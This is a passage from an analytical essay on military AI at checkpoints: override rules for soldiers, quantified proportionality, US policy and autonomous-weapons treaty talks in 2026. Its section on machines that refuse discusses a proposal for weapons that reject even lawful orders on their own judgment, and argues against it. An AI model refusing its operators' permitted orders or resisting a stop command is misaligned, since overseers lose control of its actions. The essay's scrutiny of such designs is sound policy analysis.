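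Armies already require a second approval for some attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reportedly needed the defence secretary's permission for air strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Similar rules for firing against a machine's warning could save many lives. If 100,000 cars reach our checkpoint and 100 of them carry bombs, the soldiers will want to fire against the machine's warning about 1,000 times, and will be right only four or five times. If a second soldier with the same error rates has to agree, and his mistakes are unrelated to the first soldier's, they will fire on about 10 harmless cars and still stop four of the bombers.

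The second soldier would make many of the same mistakes, especially if he had just heard the first one shout that there was a bomb. There may also be no time to ask him. The army could waive the second approval in emergencies, but nearly every decision to fire at a checkpoint feels like an emergency, so the waiver might apply almost every time.

A disciplinary presumption would go further by requiring the soldier to justify himself. This is much easier to defend than a presumption that he committed a war crime. An army takes a guard off a checkpoint mainly to protect drivers, so it can act on weaker evidence and for carelessness, while a war crime conviction depends on what the guard knew or intended. But discipline can also mean a court-martial, which can imprison a soldier for neglecting his duty. A presumption seems unfair there for the same reason as in any other criminal trial, so it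 is better suited to retraining or reassignment.

The army would also have to define good reasons for firing, much as the collision-avoidance rule specifies when pilots may depart from an instruction. These could include a known fault or information that the machine's sensors could not detect. An army that hid the machine's faults from its soldiers, as happened with Patriot, should not presume anything against them.

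A parliament could go further and create a specific offence, such as disabling a safeguard and firing while aware of a serious risk that the target was civilian. Adding a war crime to the Rome Statute would require two-thirds of the member states to adopt an amendment, which would bind only the members that accepted it. This can be slow. States agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, for example, but did not add their use to the Statute's list of crimes until 2017.

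If overriding a better machine were an international crime, guilt would also depend heavily on what each army owned. Two soldiers in different armies might shoot at the same kind of car with the same belief about who was in it, and only the one whose army had bought a machine would be a criminal. That is a version of the parity of capabilities that the United States rejects. Armies would also have a reason to buy machines that never gave warnings. A crime of recklessly attacking civilians would cover both soldiers, and the machine's warning could be evidence that the soldier who received it knew the risk.

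### Whether numbers improve judgement

The stricter rules in this sequence rely on error rates, estimates and thresholds. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer and co-author of *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argues that quantifying targeting decisions in this way erodes human judgement. Proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would decide, which involves values and context as well as prediction. If software estimates 3 civilian deaths and a commander's orders set a limit of 5, he may check only that 3 is less than 5. After doing this for dozens of targets a day, he may find it hard to say why 5 would have been acceptable, or to notice when even 1 would be too many.

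The opposing argument is that numbers make the law more objective. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal found proportionality hard to apply because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values" (quoted by Anderson and Waxman). The committee also doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh civilian lives the same way. If so, whether a family survives may depend partly on which officer is on duty. Under a common estimate and limit, similar families would be treated alike, and lawyers could criticise the limit openly instead of guessing what a commander had in mind.

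Both arguments seem right about different parts of the decision. How many civilians an attack will kill is a factual question, so investigators can check the estimates. If the software predicted an average of 3 deaths per strike and 100 strikes killed 450 people, its estimates were too low. A commander who trusted his instincts might never have discovered such an error. But investigations cannot show that 5 was the right limit. That is a moral and legal judgement that someone has to defend, and writing it into software does not make it more objective.

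How much a machine's refusal should count depends on why it refused. If it detected children in the car, a soldier who disagrees is disputing a fact, and the machine may have better evidence. But if it refused because its estimate was over the limit, he may accept the estimate and dispute only the limit. The machine's accuracy then gives him no reason to defer, though his orders might.

### Machines that refuse

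Some lawyers want machines to be able to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Grimal and Pollard imagine a missile that finds a hospital beside its target and destroys itself before it arrives. They think future commanders will have to use such systems as part of their duty to take precautions, and will have to "respect" a refusal.

Under the proposed "robot rules of engagement", several components would each check one aspect of an order. The machine would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality. It would also look for signs that human flaws, such as a desire for revenge or self-preservation, lay behind the order. It should refuse even a lawful order if it found evidence of human error.

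That last test goes too far, because a guard whose friend died yesterday may be furious and still be right that the approaching car carries a bomb. His anger is a good reason to recheck his evidence, but it does not show that the driver is a civilian. A machine would also have to infer the guard's motives from his voice or behaviour, which could be harder than recognising the car.

Armies also disagree about which orders a soldier may refuse. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice requires orders to be compatible with human dignity and to serve a military purpose. The same machine might therefore need different settings in each army. Grimal and Pollard also assume that their machines will make decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as conscious. A simpler machine, such as one with Arkin's ethical governor,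 could do much of what theirs would do.

Any power a robot has to refuse orders should cover only orders to attack. A robot that could also refuse an order to stop might keep firing at a car in which the soldier could see children. The soldier has a legal duty to cancel such an attack, so he needs a stop button that the robot cannot override.

A machine can also be wrong to refuse to fire. How much harm this does depends on how common bombers are and on whether the soldier can overrule the machine. Suppose he cannot, and has no other weapon. If a bomber who gets through kills ten people and a mistaken shot kills a family of four, as we assumed before, locking the soldier out saves lives on average unless more than about 1 car in 12 carries a bomb. But the enemy might discover a disguise, perhaps as simple as two child-sized dolls on the back seat, that always fools the machine and never fools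 the soldier. Locking him out would then cause more deaths than it prevents if more than about 1 car in 230 carries a bomb.

Grimal and Pollard compare refusal to the systems that stop a pilot from stalling an aircraft, and acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning one grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty update could similarly make every copy of a checkpoint lock refuse at once. An army could reduce this danger by letting two people release the lock together, as in Arkin's design. They would need to be able to release it quickly, but not so easily that they did it out of habit.

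Even a machine that refused every unlawful order might kill people whom a soldier would spare. Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law better than people, but object that such weapons would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". They think people's freedom to hold back from a lawful attack is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping war humane. They find some support for a duty of human control in the general principles of the law of war, and more in human rights law.

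Programmers could make the machine more merciful. If soldiers spare 10 of every 100 lawful targets, the machine could spare 10 too, or 20, and the people it spared might not care that nobody had chosen to spare them. But, as with a rule against firing at children, the army would have to choose the exceptions in advance, and it might remove them when the war was going badly. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is most persuasive when it defends a soldier who stops a machine from making a lawful attack. It doesn't support a soldier who overrides the machine in order to fire, because he is not showing restraint. Soldiers' freedom to show mercy would also mean little if an army punished them whenever their mercy turned out to be a mistake.

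### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2023. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), it says designers should let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and "appropriate" could mean anything from pressing a button for each shot to making a decision hours earlier.

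In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

The US military has already revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Officials approved the revision in April but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical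 operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future.

This would be a move from level 3 to level 4 on the five-level scale. At level 4, a guard's main job is to stop the machine, so rules that discouraged him from intervening would do much more damage than they do now.

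According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, the doctrine tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control. NDTV reports that it also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Anderson and Waxman advised the American government in 2012 to develop its own standards for such weapons, resist its instinct for secrecy and explain its principles to the world. This doctrine is unpublished, so it does not explain its principles to the world, and outsiders cannot tell what a soldier who disagrees with the machine is supposed to do.

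Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn to get equipment faster from a procurement system that lags behind technology (C4ISRNET, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). By December, a memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command could also collect override records from every unit and find patterns that no single checkpoint would reveal, though that is not its announced purpose.

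### Who may build in a refusal

The American government has also been arguing with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about who can limit the military's use of AI. AP reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth said the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By the start of October, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline on C4ISRNET.

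The June memorandum supports the government's side in this argument. It directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The White House said no entity should be able to "disable, degrade, or modify" military AI "without prior approval" (quoted in Gokmen, 2026, *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*).

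A company knows a lot about where its model fails, and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a task at which it would kill the wrong people. But a soldier needs to know that a supplier won't switch off his equipment during a battle, and voters can remove a government more easily than they can remove a company's managers. A limit in a contract also differs from a machine's refusal to fire, because the soldier may never have heard of the contract. Using the machine in breach of it would therefore be very weak evidence of what he knew.

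The memorandum doesn't seem to rule out Arkin's governor or a lock that the army has requested. It requires military AI to be "steerable, and controllable", as Mondaq quotes it, and an army can control a lock if its officers choose the rules. The machine Grimal and Pollard propose, which would decide for itself which lawful orders to refuse, would be much harder to reconcile with that requirement.

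### The treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty they later expanded to ban blinding lasers. In 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible new instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

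The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

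About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed to win enough support. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. Diplomats told reporters that Russia's procedural objections had already led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

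The UN General Assembly works by majority vote and has been more willing to act. It adopted its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not binding, and support from countries that will never build such weapons is not enough without the countries that will.

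The International Committee of the Red Cross said the Geneva conference had missed an opportunity. The committee wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has said that people should supervise the permitted weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

Under such a treaty, the checkpoint machine probably could not fire by itself, at least if its purpose was to attack the people in the cars. It could still classify a car and advise the soldier. The law would require a working stop button on weapons that remained legal, such as those that intercept missiles, and an army would find it hard to punish soldiers merely for pressing it. The proposals mainly restrain machines, so they would do less to settle what should happen to a soldier who fires when the machine advises against it.

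If the talks stall again, the countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as some observers suggested after Geneva. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have more than 100 members, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither.
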